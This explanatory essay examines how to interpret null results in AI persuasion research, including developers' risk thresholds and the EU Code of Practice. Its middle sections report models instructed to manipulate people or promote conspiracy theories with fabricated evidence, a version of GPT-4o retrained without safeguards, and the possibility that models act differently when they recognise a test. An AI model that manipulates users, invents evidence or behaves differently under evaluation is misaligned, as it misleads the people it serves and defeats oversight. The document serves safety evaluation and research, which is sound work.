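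Election results can't settle the question either. The Republicans' defeat doesn't show that their AI adverts failed, because nobody knows how the party would have done without them. A one-point national shift, the size of Kalla's covert effect, is about a third of the margin of error in a typical poll of 1,000 people. It could decide a close race without anyone being able to tell what caused it.

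Randomised field tests would solve this problem, but they are difficult too, because so few voters would talk to the chatbot. Suppose a firm like Vector randomly chose which voters to text. If 1.2% of those texted had a conversation and one conversation in 25 changed a voting intention, the average effect per voter texted would be about 0.05 percentage points. Detecting an effect that small with 80% probability would take roughly 18 million people in each group, several times the number of texts Vector sent.

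The firm could instead wait until a voter replied, then randomly assign them to a persuasive chatbot or one that only answered questions. If 35,000 conversations were split evenly and everyone answered a later survey, the minimum detectable effect would be about 1.5 points, small enough to show whether the conversations worked as well as those in the election experiments. The reply rate would show how many people these conversations could reach.

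## Developers' findings that a model falls below a persuasion risk threshold

Academic researchers usually ask whether a chatbot changes minds at all, or whether it changes them more than something else does. A company about to release a model needs to know whether it is persuasive enough to be dangerous. Some developers set a threshold for this, test the model and report whether it falls below the threshold.

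A finding that a model falls below a risk threshold differs from a null result, in which the confidence interval includes zero. To support that finding, the whole interval should lie below the threshold, whether or not it includes zero. The table shows invented results for a threshold of 10 points.

| Model | Effect (95% interval) | Different from zero? | Below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 (4 to 8) | Yes | Yes |
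| B | 6 (−1 to 13) | No | Not established |
| C | 1 (−1 to 3) | No | Yes |

A null result does not show that a model is below a developer's persuasion risk threshold, and a clearly persuasive model can still be below it. Choosing the threshold is harder than running the test, because the developer has to decide how much persuasion would cause serious harm, and no experiment measures that directly.

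### OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling catastrophic risks, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models' ability to act autonomously. It rated each risk from low to critical. The company would not release a model that passed the threshold for high risk until safeguards brought the rating down to medium.

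OpenAI's safety report *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) describes separate persuasion tests for text and voice. In the text tests, people read articles by GPT-4o or chatted with it about political topics, and OpenAI compared the effects with those of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive than the writers overall, but it was in three of twelve comparisons. This put text just inside the medium range under thresholds that OpenAI had registered in advance.

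GPT-4o's three wins in twelve comparisons are hard to interpret because the system card doesn't define a win. If GPT-4o only needed a higher estimate, three is a poor score, since two equally good persuaders would each win about six times. If it had to be significantly better, then it really was better on some topics, because chance alone would produce three or more wins only about 0.3% of the time, assuming the comparisons were independent.

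For the voice tests, OpenAI surveyed over 3,800 people in American states where one party was almost certain to win the Senate race. Participants heard a recording of GPT-4o or a human, or had a spoken conversation with one of them, and then said which party they would hypothetically prefer. GPT-4o's recordings had 78% of the effect of the human ones, and its conversations had 65%. A week later, the effect was 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI recordings. The text of the system card doesn't give the size of the original effect, but if these figures are percentage points, 0.8 could be a large part of it. OpenAI rated voice as low risk for persuasion.

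OpenAI tested GPT-4o's persuasiveness in text and in voice. Neither test found an overall advantage over humans, but text received the higher risk rating. This doesn't show that GPT-4o was less persuasive aloud, because the text test measured opinions on a single political topic, while the voice test measured party preference, which is probably harder to shift.

Under the framework, a model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category. GPT-4o scored above low only in persuasion, so its persuasion rating made it a medium risk overall.

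The finding also applied only to the versions OpenAI tested, not to the later version that was more persuasive in the large retest of conversations.

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met these criteria. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its published rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

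In its announcement, OpenAI didn't say which criteria persuasion failed to meet. The last criterion is a likely candidate, since opinions usually shift slowly and people have time to answer a bad argument. "Net new" is another, because propaganda is much older than AI. It is harder to argue that persuasion failed the measurability criterion, because OpenAI had already measured it.

Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected specifically to the removal of persuasion from the framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but objected that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. His objection was general, but it applies to persuasion too, because further training can make a model more persuasive.

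Persuasion had been GPT-4o's highest-rated risk eight months before OpenAI's decision, so the decision was not a finding that its models were harmless. The new approach of restricting campaigns has some logic, because it limits exposure, which may matter more than how well a model argues. But restrictions work only if OpenAI catches the people who break them, and without a threshold, no set level of persuasiveness would trigger extra safeguards.

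Other developers formally assess the risk. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework that September. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists it as one of three dangerous capabilities the company assesses, along with cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction.

### Google's manipulation threshold

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how the company gets from a test to a decision about release:

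1. Google works out how a model could cause severe harm and defines a "critical capability level", the minimum ability a model would need to do so.
2. It sets an alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before a model reaches that level.
3. It tests the model and compares the results with the alert threshold.
4. If it concludes that the model hasn't reached the critical level, it treats the risk as acceptable and can release the model. If the model has crossed the alert threshold, Google first examines it more closely.

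A model reaches Google's manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to add to severe harm. The definition sets no minimum for the size of the change or the number of people affected. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially. It also recommends against costly security measures for models that reach it, because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself. This reasoning resembles OpenAI's concern with instantaneous harm, but Google kept manipulation as a category and recommended lighter protection.

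#### The verdict on Gemini 3 Pro

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 British adults. Some talked about a public issue with a Gemini model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read cards with common arguments for or against a position. Google measured changes in belief and whether people would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

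Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than the cards on most measures. In the same study, it was not significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google reported that the results did not come near the alert threshold and concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

The null result comparing Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro is weak evidence that persuasiveness hadn't increased. Only 421 participants talked with a chatbot. If they were split equally between the two models, the minimum detectable effect would be about 14 percentage points for an outcome that half of people show. Even with 421 people per model, it would be about 10 points. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor. Google saw no evidence that these techniques made the model more effective, but the study could have missed a substantial gain.

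Comparing each model only with the one before can also miss gradual change. If each generation were 3 points more persuasive than the last and the test reliably detected only differences of 10 points or more, most comparisons would show no significant improvement, but the fifth model would be 12 points ahead of the first. Google also compares its models with the cards, which would reveal the total gain.

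Outsiders can't check how far below the alert threshold the model was, because the report's section on manipulation doesn't give the threshold's value. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, similarly complained that the safety report for a later Google model often gave scores with no way to tell what they meant.

#### Results from three countries

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a much larger set of experiments on Gemini 3 Pro. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked with a chatbot instructed to use manipulative techniques, some talked with one that had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and a third group read one-sided cards. The conversations were about public policy, investing in fictional funds or choosing between fictional health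 supplements.

| Subject | Effect on beliefs, compared with the cards | Effect on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both chatbots changed beliefs more | More people were willing to sign a petition, but there was no clear effect on donations |
| Investing | Both chatbots changed beliefs more | More people invested bonus money, but there was no clear effect on requests to see an adviser |
| Health | The chatbot told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences; the other strengthened existing preferences less often than the cards | No clear effect |

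The researchers suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics may have made it less engaging, and participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on those topics. The comparator may also have been stronger, since the health cards were presented as showing reviews from a focus group and persuaded people more than the cards on other subjects did.

Results also varied by country, with Indian participants differing significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. The study in the Gemini 3 Pro safety report had tested only British adults, and only on public issues. That is a narrow basis for a conclusion about high-stakes situations in general, especially as the chatbots were more effective on investing.

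Akbulut and colleagues reported their results as odds ratios, which can also make a threshold hard to interpret. The odds of an action are the share of people who take it divided by the share who don't. An odds ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 50% to 67% or from 5% to 9.5%, and the first change affects nearly four times as many people.

The researchers note that they tested only typed, one-to-one conversations and, for ethical reasons, couldn't expose people to real harm. They also didn't test the model as a tool for writing propaganda, which is how Goldstein and colleagues tested GPT-3. A finding based on this method is therefore weak evidence about the risk when an operator uses the model to write articles or adverts.

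### When the model refuses

A model can score low on a persuasion test because it refuses to do the task. For example, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue either for or against it.

In the last of four experiments, 1,272 people talked with one of four leading models. The researchers kept each model's normal safeguards but allowed it to invent evidence. The table shows the results when they told the models to promote the theory.

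| Model | Conversations in which it tried | Change in belief, in points (95% interval) | Claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 (19.9 to 26.4) | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 (17.2 to 24.5) | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 (11.1 to 21.2) | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 (−17.4 to −10.6) | 3.6% |

*Changes from before to after the conversation, without a control group.*

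GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations, despite its instructions. It was plainly persuasive, since it lowered people's belief in the theory by 14 points, but a test that measured only the average change in belief would put it below any persuasion risk threshold.

The average doesn't measure how persuasive GPT-5.2 was when it did promote a theory. The average would be about the same if GPT-5.2 raised belief by 20 points in the 21.4% of conversations where it tried and belief fell by about 23 points in the others, or if it had no effect when it tried and belief fell by about 18 points in the others. Either drop is plausible, because the other three models lowered belief by 17 to 25 points when the researchers told them to argue against the theories.

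Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 points in this experiment, although Google had found it below the critical level. The two findings are compatible because Google's level requires severe harm, and Costello and colleagues chose people who were already unsure. A model can therefore be this persuasive in an experiment and still fall below Google's level.

Whether a model falls below a threshold can also depend on which outcome the developer measures. Claude, Grok and Gemini raised belief by 16 to 23 points, but the share of people who said they would publicly post in favour of the theory rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these smaller increases was statistically significant. A model might therefore fall below a threshold based on willingness to post but exceed one based on belief.

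#### Testing without safeguards

Developers can check whether refusals lower a model's measured persuasiveness by testing a version without safeguards. Costello and colleagues did this with GPT-4o. A version retrained to remove almost all safeguards raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.6 points, and the standard version raised it by 11.9. The difference was not significant, with an interval from −0.4 to 3.9. Both versions tried to persuade in 97% of these conversations, so refusals had little effect on the standard version's result. The experiment with GPT-5.2 tested the model only with its normal safeguards, so it does not show how persuasive that model could be without them.

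Refusals can account for part of a fall in persuasion. When Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its average effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to about 4.6. It failed to promote the theory in 14.8% of conversations, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The effect in the remaining conversations must have been about 7.8 points, so refusals explain a little under half of the drop. The rest came from GPT-4o being less persuasive when it had to argue honestly for something that was usually false.

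A model's refusal to promote conspiracy theories is still a real protection, because most people use the model as its developer released it. Under its framework, Google first assesses what a model could do without safeguards, then the risk that remains once they are in place. GPT-5.2's result is good evidence about the remaining risk from ordinary users who instruct it to promote conspiracy theories, but weak evidence about an operator who finds a way around the refusals or a later model that refuses less often.

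### When simulated people replace real ones

Recruiting thousands of people is slow, so developers sometimes have another AI play the user. In part of Google's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, a chatbot played a person making a decision, Gemini tried to influence it, and an automated system counted the manipulative techniques Gemini used. This method measures how often a model uses such techniques, but not whether they would change people's minds. Google therefore based its verdict mainly on its study of human participants.

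Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative techniques more often in simulated conversations than in real ones, probably because simulated users behave differently. If a developer measured persuasion with simulated users, a weak persuader could look dangerous because the users gave in too easily, or a strong one could look safe because they never changed their minds.

The frequency of manipulation often didn't predict its success, which makes simulations less useful. In the public policy experiments, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative technique when the researchers had told it to use such techniques, compared with 8.8% when they hadn't. The two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed beliefs or behaviour.

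### When little elicitation is tried

A developer can also underestimate a model's persuasive ability by not trying hard enough to elicit it. Google had Gemini 3 Pro persuade people and offered it manipulative techniques, which is a more demanding test than a neutral task. But manipulation isn't necessarily the most persuasive approach. In the large retest, the most persuasive instruction was to supply many facts. Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour. These were only correlations, and Gemini may have used such appeals more with stubborn people, but they are a reason to test other strategies.

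OpenAI tried various methods to bring out GPT-4o's abilities, including custom training "where relevant". The card doesn't specify whether this included training the model to persuade. Such training might have changed the rating, because the text result was on the border between low and medium. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines this possibility in its assessment of weapons risks.

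Google acknowledges in its framework that outsiders may work far harder to bring out a model's abilities than the company does when testing them. An alert threshold set well below the critical level can allow for this, but only if the gap is big enough to cover gains like those that a better prompt and a reward model produced in the large retest.

Developers also have to decide when an old finding no longer applies. Google tests a new version if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, which it judges partly by general benchmarks. Those benchmarks may be a poor guide to persuasiveness, since Grok 4 was less persuasive than its test scores would suggest. A model could therefore become much more persuasive without improving enough on general benchmarks to prompt a new persuasion test.

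## How to state the limits of a null result

Medical researchers overstated null results long before AI persuasion experiments began. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited only 100. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

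In another case, an overview of 24 trials found that clot-dissolving drugs cut deaths after a heart attack by 22%, but only five of the trials had found a significant effect on their own. Altman and Bland say the many non-significant trials long delayed recognition of the benefit of streptokinase, the main drug tested.

Economists still treat non-significant results as evidence of no effect. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald, 2025) found 279 claims of no effect based on non-significant results in abstracts from five leading journals. More than 72% of these claims had no qualification, such as the size of the estimate or a remark that evidence was lacking.

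Studies of AI persuasion need more qualification than most, because the systems they test keep changing.

### A reporting checklist

| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The comparator and the people tested | A tie with a human doesn't mean that neither can persuade, and other audiences may respond differently |
| The confidence interval and the effects it excludes | Two results can both be "not significant" when only one excludes a large effect |
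| The margin for "too small to matter", and when the researchers chose it | With a margin chosen afterwards, almost any null can pass as "no effect" |
| The exact model version, the test dates and the safeguards | Companies update models without renaming them, and refusals can hide what a model can do |
| The prompts, extra training and operator skill tried | The null covers only the effort that went into the test |
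| The medium, length and exposure | A tie in short texts may not hold in long conversations, and few people may ever see the message |
| A positive control | Without one, a weak persuader looks the same as a test that can't detect persuasion |
| The likely direction of each limitation | Readers need to know whether the true effect is probably larger or smaller |
| The changes that should trigger a retest | Otherwise people will keep citing the null after it has stopped applying |

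An abstract doesn't have room for all of this. Lakens says that an abstract claiming equivalence should at least give the margin. In AI persuasion studies, it should also give the comparator, the interval and the model version.

### Setting the margin

In *Testing Hypotheses of No Meaningful Effect*, the political scientist Rainey (2013) says that anyone claiming an effect is negligible should compare its 90% confidence interval with the smallest effect of interest, as in an equivalence test. He applies this to a theory that negative campaigning discourages voting only among people whose preferred candidate is attacked, and finds that an effect that should be absent under the theory could be as large as 9%. In *Arguing for a Negligible Effect* (2014), he calls the usual argument, which relies on a non-significant estimate, "quite weak".

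Researchers can also say which effect sizes their results exclude, without running a formal test. The statistics blog Data Colada quotes a World Bank paper on whether financial training changed how often migrants sent money home. The interval for the effect ran from −4.3% to 2.5%, which the paper called "a relatively precise zero effect". Readers can then judge for themselves whether 4.3% is small.

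Lakens notes that CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines for medical trials, expects researchers to fix the margin in advance, and he recommends the same for psychology. If researchers have no practical reason to choose one margin over another, he suggests using the smallest effect they have enough participants to detect. The margin then depends on how many participants they can afford. With 100 people in each group, he calculates a margin of about 0.41 standard deviations. On an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 28 points, that is about 11.5 points, so passing the test would rule out only very large differences.

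*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) has a good way to label null results that persuasion researchers could adopt. The paper examines flaws in a test of sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with its user. One comparison, on 196 questions, passed an equivalence test with a margin of 4.5 percentage points, and the paper calls it a "confirmed null". Another had fewer questions, so its margin was 15.2 points, and the paper calls it "unresolved".

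### Evidence for a null in *Just the Facts*

In their conspiracy study, Costello and colleagues supported their null results with Bayes factors. For example, the Bayes factor was 9.12 for telling the AI to inform people instead of persuading them, and 6.52 for warning people that the AI would try to change their minds. Both count as substantial evidence for no difference.

These factors depend heavily on the prior, and the researchers calculated them after seeing the data. The published figures are close to what a normal prior with a standard deviation of 20 points would give. Under that prior, a difference larger than 10.9 points, the whole effect of the standard conversation, is more likely than not. A standard deviation of 5 points seems more realistic for a change in instructions or framing, and it would reduce the factors to about 2.4 and 1.9, too low to count as substantial evidence.

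Costello and colleagues have a better argument for their nulls. Lakens points out that a badly run experiment can make an effect look absent, so a null needs some evidence that the experiment worked. In this study, telling the AI to avoid facts and reasoning made it 7.2 points less persuasive. This was a positive control, showing that the experiment could detect a difference between versions of the AI. A comparison with an unrelated chat would have shown only that the experiment could detect persuasion.

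They also limited their conclusion to what they could detect. They estimated at least a 97% chance that each of the other six changes in that experiment left at least half of the effect intact, and concluded that none of the features they had removed was necessary for a large effect. They added that a feature could still make a smaller contribution, and that they had not varied the features in combination. The second limitation matters if two features can substitute for each other, since removing either one alone would produce a null result even if removing both would not.

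### Which way each limitation points

A list of limitations is more useful if it tells readers how each one probably distorts the result.

| Limitation | Probable error |
|---|---|
| Very short messages | Understates AI's lead over people, because AI can't use its extra facts |
| Unskilled human persuaders | Overstates AI's lead over people in general |
| An audience that mostly agrees already | Understates the better persuader's lead |
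| Participants who have to read or reply | Overstates influence outside the experiment |
| A model that often refuses | Understates what it could do without safeguards |
| Only one prompt | Unclear, because a prompt that helps one model can hurt another |

Researchers can sometimes estimate how much dropout could distort a result. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, 5.1% of people dropped out of the full conversation, compared with 2.4% of the control group. If the least persuaded people had left, the estimated effect would be too high. The researchers therefore recalculated the effect by counting everyone who dropped out as unmoved, and it fell only from about 13.1 points to 12.5.

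### A sensitivity check

Suppose an AI and a human each move opinion by 8 points relative to a control group. The difference between them is 0, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 1.6. The 90% interval runs from about −1.3 to 1.3, so the result passes an equivalence test with a 2-point margin fixed in advance.

We can then work out how much the AI would have to improve to overturn this tie. If its effect rises by a proportion g while the human's stays the same, the new difference is

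$$8(1+g) - 8 = 8g$$

This exceeds the top of the interval when g is greater than 1.6/8, or 20%. The studies described earlier give some plausible values for g.

| Assumed change to the AI | AI's effect | Lead over the human | Outside the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompting, +27% | 10.2 | +2.2 | Yes |
| Post-training, +51% | 12.1 | +4.1 | Yes |
| Post-training, as commercial models responded, +0.63 points | 8.6 | +0.6 | No |
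| The same better prompt, as GPT-4.1 responded, −26% | 5.9 | −2.1 | Yes, in the human's favour |

Either of the gains in the first two rows would end the tie, because it would put the AI's lead outside the interval. Both gains came from techniques that researchers had tested by early 2025.

The calculation is a sensitivity check, not a forecast, because it applies a gain from some models to another model that may respond differently. With the same prompt, the AI is 2.2 points ahead in one row and 2.1 points behind in another. The 51% gain came from a small model whose effect rose by 3.1 points. Adding 3.1 points instead of multiplying by 1.51 would give the AI a lead of 3.1 points, not 4.1. The hypothetical AI may also have had a good prompt already, or the human might improve with practice. The calculation also doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to make these changes.

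The new 2.2-point lead would also have a margin of error. If the original estimates for the AI and the human were equally precise, its interval would run from about 0.3 to 4.0 points, even with no uncertainty about the 27%.

### Two sentences rewritten

A press release about the invented experiment might claim:

> AI is no more persuasive than a human.

This covers every AI, every human and every setting. A better version, with some invented details, would be:

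> In March 2026, Model A and professional canvassers each shifted British adults' policy views by about 8 points in ten-minute text conversations. The difference was 0 points, and its 95% interval (−1.6 to 1.6) fell within the 2-point margin we had registered. We tested Model A with one prompt and no extra training. If better prompts or training made it over 20% more persuasive, its lead over the canvassers would fall outside that interval.

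Researchers can also be too cautious:

> We found no difference, but future models may be far more persuasive, so our result tells us nothing about the risk.

The result does tell us something about the risk from the system they tested:

> We tested this version of Model A with this prompt, and our data are hard to reconcile with a persuasive advantage of more than 1.6 points over canvassers in similar conversations. Better prompts or training to persuade could plausibly add 2 to 4 points. We would test both against canvassers before applying this result to a later release.

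### How long a null result lasts

Temporal validity is hard to establish because nobody can sample the future. *Knowledge Decays* (Munger, 2019) argues that findings about online behaviour go out of date unusually fast. Effects can change gradually, but new conditions can also appear that earlier researchers could not have studied. Censorship research done before smartphones, for example, could not show what would happen once many people carried cameras and had internet access. Similarly, a persuasion experiment from 2022 could not have tested a chatbot that remembered months of conversation with each user.

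Larger samples don't solve this problem. Munger cites research on an intervention that was replicated 10 times around the United States, with 508,000 households in total. The error in predicting its effect at other sites was about ten times the standard error of the estimated effect.

Publication delays make the problem worse. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger calls one experiment on social media feeds "already historical". Researchers ran it in 2020 and published it in 2023, and Instagram had switched to a heavily algorithmic feed in between.

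A simple formula shows how a null result could weaken over time:

$$\text{half-width of the interval after } t \text{ years} = 1.96\sqrt{SE^2 + t\,d^2}$$

SE is the standard error of the original estimate, and d is the standard deviation of the yearly change in the true difference. In the invented experiment, SE is about 0.8 points. If d were 1.5 points, the interval would widen from ±1.6 to ±3.3 after one year and ±4.5 after two. Even with unlimited participants, the interval would be ±2.9 after one year. The formula assumes that changes are independent and equally likely to favour either side, so it leaves out steady improvement in AI, which would also shift the centre of the interval. *Bounding Knowledge Decay From Agnostic Temporal Generalization* derives more rigorous bounds on this growing uncertainty, under assumptions of varying strictness.

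Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024), in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, think Munger may be too pessimistic. They argue that all inference requires assumptions, and that some are reasonable because we understand the mechanism. For example, we expect a light switch to work tomorrow because we know how it works today.

Their argument is persuasive and gives researchers a good reason to find out why a null occurred. If AI and humans tie because both are limited to 50-word messages, the tie will probably last as long as the limit does, but a tie that nobody can explain could end with the next release. Jang and colleagues also point out that change often comes from people adapting to incentives. Operators have a strong incentive to copy a prompt that works, so a null from a weak prompt will probably go out of date quickly.

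### When to retest

Researchers should choose the triggers for a retest when they publish the null. For the invented experiment, they might be:

| Trigger | Reason |
|---|---|
| A new model version, even under the same name | Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points |
| A prompt or training method that raises persuasion by more than 20% in a similar model | A gain of that size would overturn the tie |
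| Weaker safeguards, or a way around them | The model may do things that it refused to do in the test |
| Voice, memory or much longer replies | The AI may gain more from them than a human would |
| A clear change in the human persuaders' effect | The audience may have changed |
| Twelve months without any of these | Audiences and operators can change without anyone noticing |

A retest the same size as the original experiment could miss an improvement big enough to overturn the tie. If attitude changes varied as much as they did in the large retest of conversations, about 770 people in each group would produce the invented interval of ±1.6 points. Detecting a 1.6-point improvement between the old and new versions with 80% probability would take about 1,570 in each.

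### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Code describes how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies don't have to use it, and they can demonstrate compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and enforcement was due to begin a year later. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

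According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that these companies must always assess under the Code, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies must keep assessing and reducing each risk until it reaches an acceptable level. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, adds that they must write scenarios describing how each risk could arise in the real world.

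These scenarios can help companies decide how much elicitation a test needs. A null result from one plain prompt is more relevant to a scenario where an ordinary user asks for a persuasive post than to one where a foreign intelligence service tries to influence an election. If a company reports its prompts, training and operators, a regulator can see which scenarios its null result covers.

### Do caveats make every null worthless?

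Someone could dismiss any null result by saying that future models may be stronger, a caveat too vague for any experiment to refute. Lakens makes a similar complaint about psychological theories that don't specify which effects would be too small to support them. A supporter of such a theory can respond to any non-significant result by claiming that the effect exists but was too small for the study to detect.

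A useful caveat includes a factor that could change the result, a plausible size for the change, and a way to test for it. "Future models may be stronger" has none of these. A better caveat for the invented experiment would be that a prompt asking for many facts could make the AI 27% more persuasive, which the researchers could test by randomly assigning about 860 people to each prompt.

Caveats like this can turn out to be wrong, or right but unimportant. Hackenburg and Margetts were right that their null result for personal data might be a lower bound, but the gain from using it in the large retest was only 0.43 points.

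Nobody can yet estimate the effect of some possible changes, such as a training method that hasn't been invented. These changes could matter more than anything on the checklist, but they would be possible whatever an experiment found, so they belong in a forecast rather than in the statement of its findings. Repeating the experiment every year is a better precaution than treating the null result as uninformative.

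People who cite null results to reassure the public should meet the same standard. Anyone who claims that AI persuasion has reached a ceiling should say what causes the ceiling, roughly how high it is and what result would prove them wrong.

Regulators don't have to wait for proof of harm before acting. Altman and Bland question whether a lack of evidence justifies inaction when public health is at stake. They say gathering more evidence matters more when the suspected harm is more serious or more people are exposed to it. By that reasoning, an imprecise null result for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users warrants a large retest soon, while the same result for a chatbot with a few thousand users might not justify the cost.
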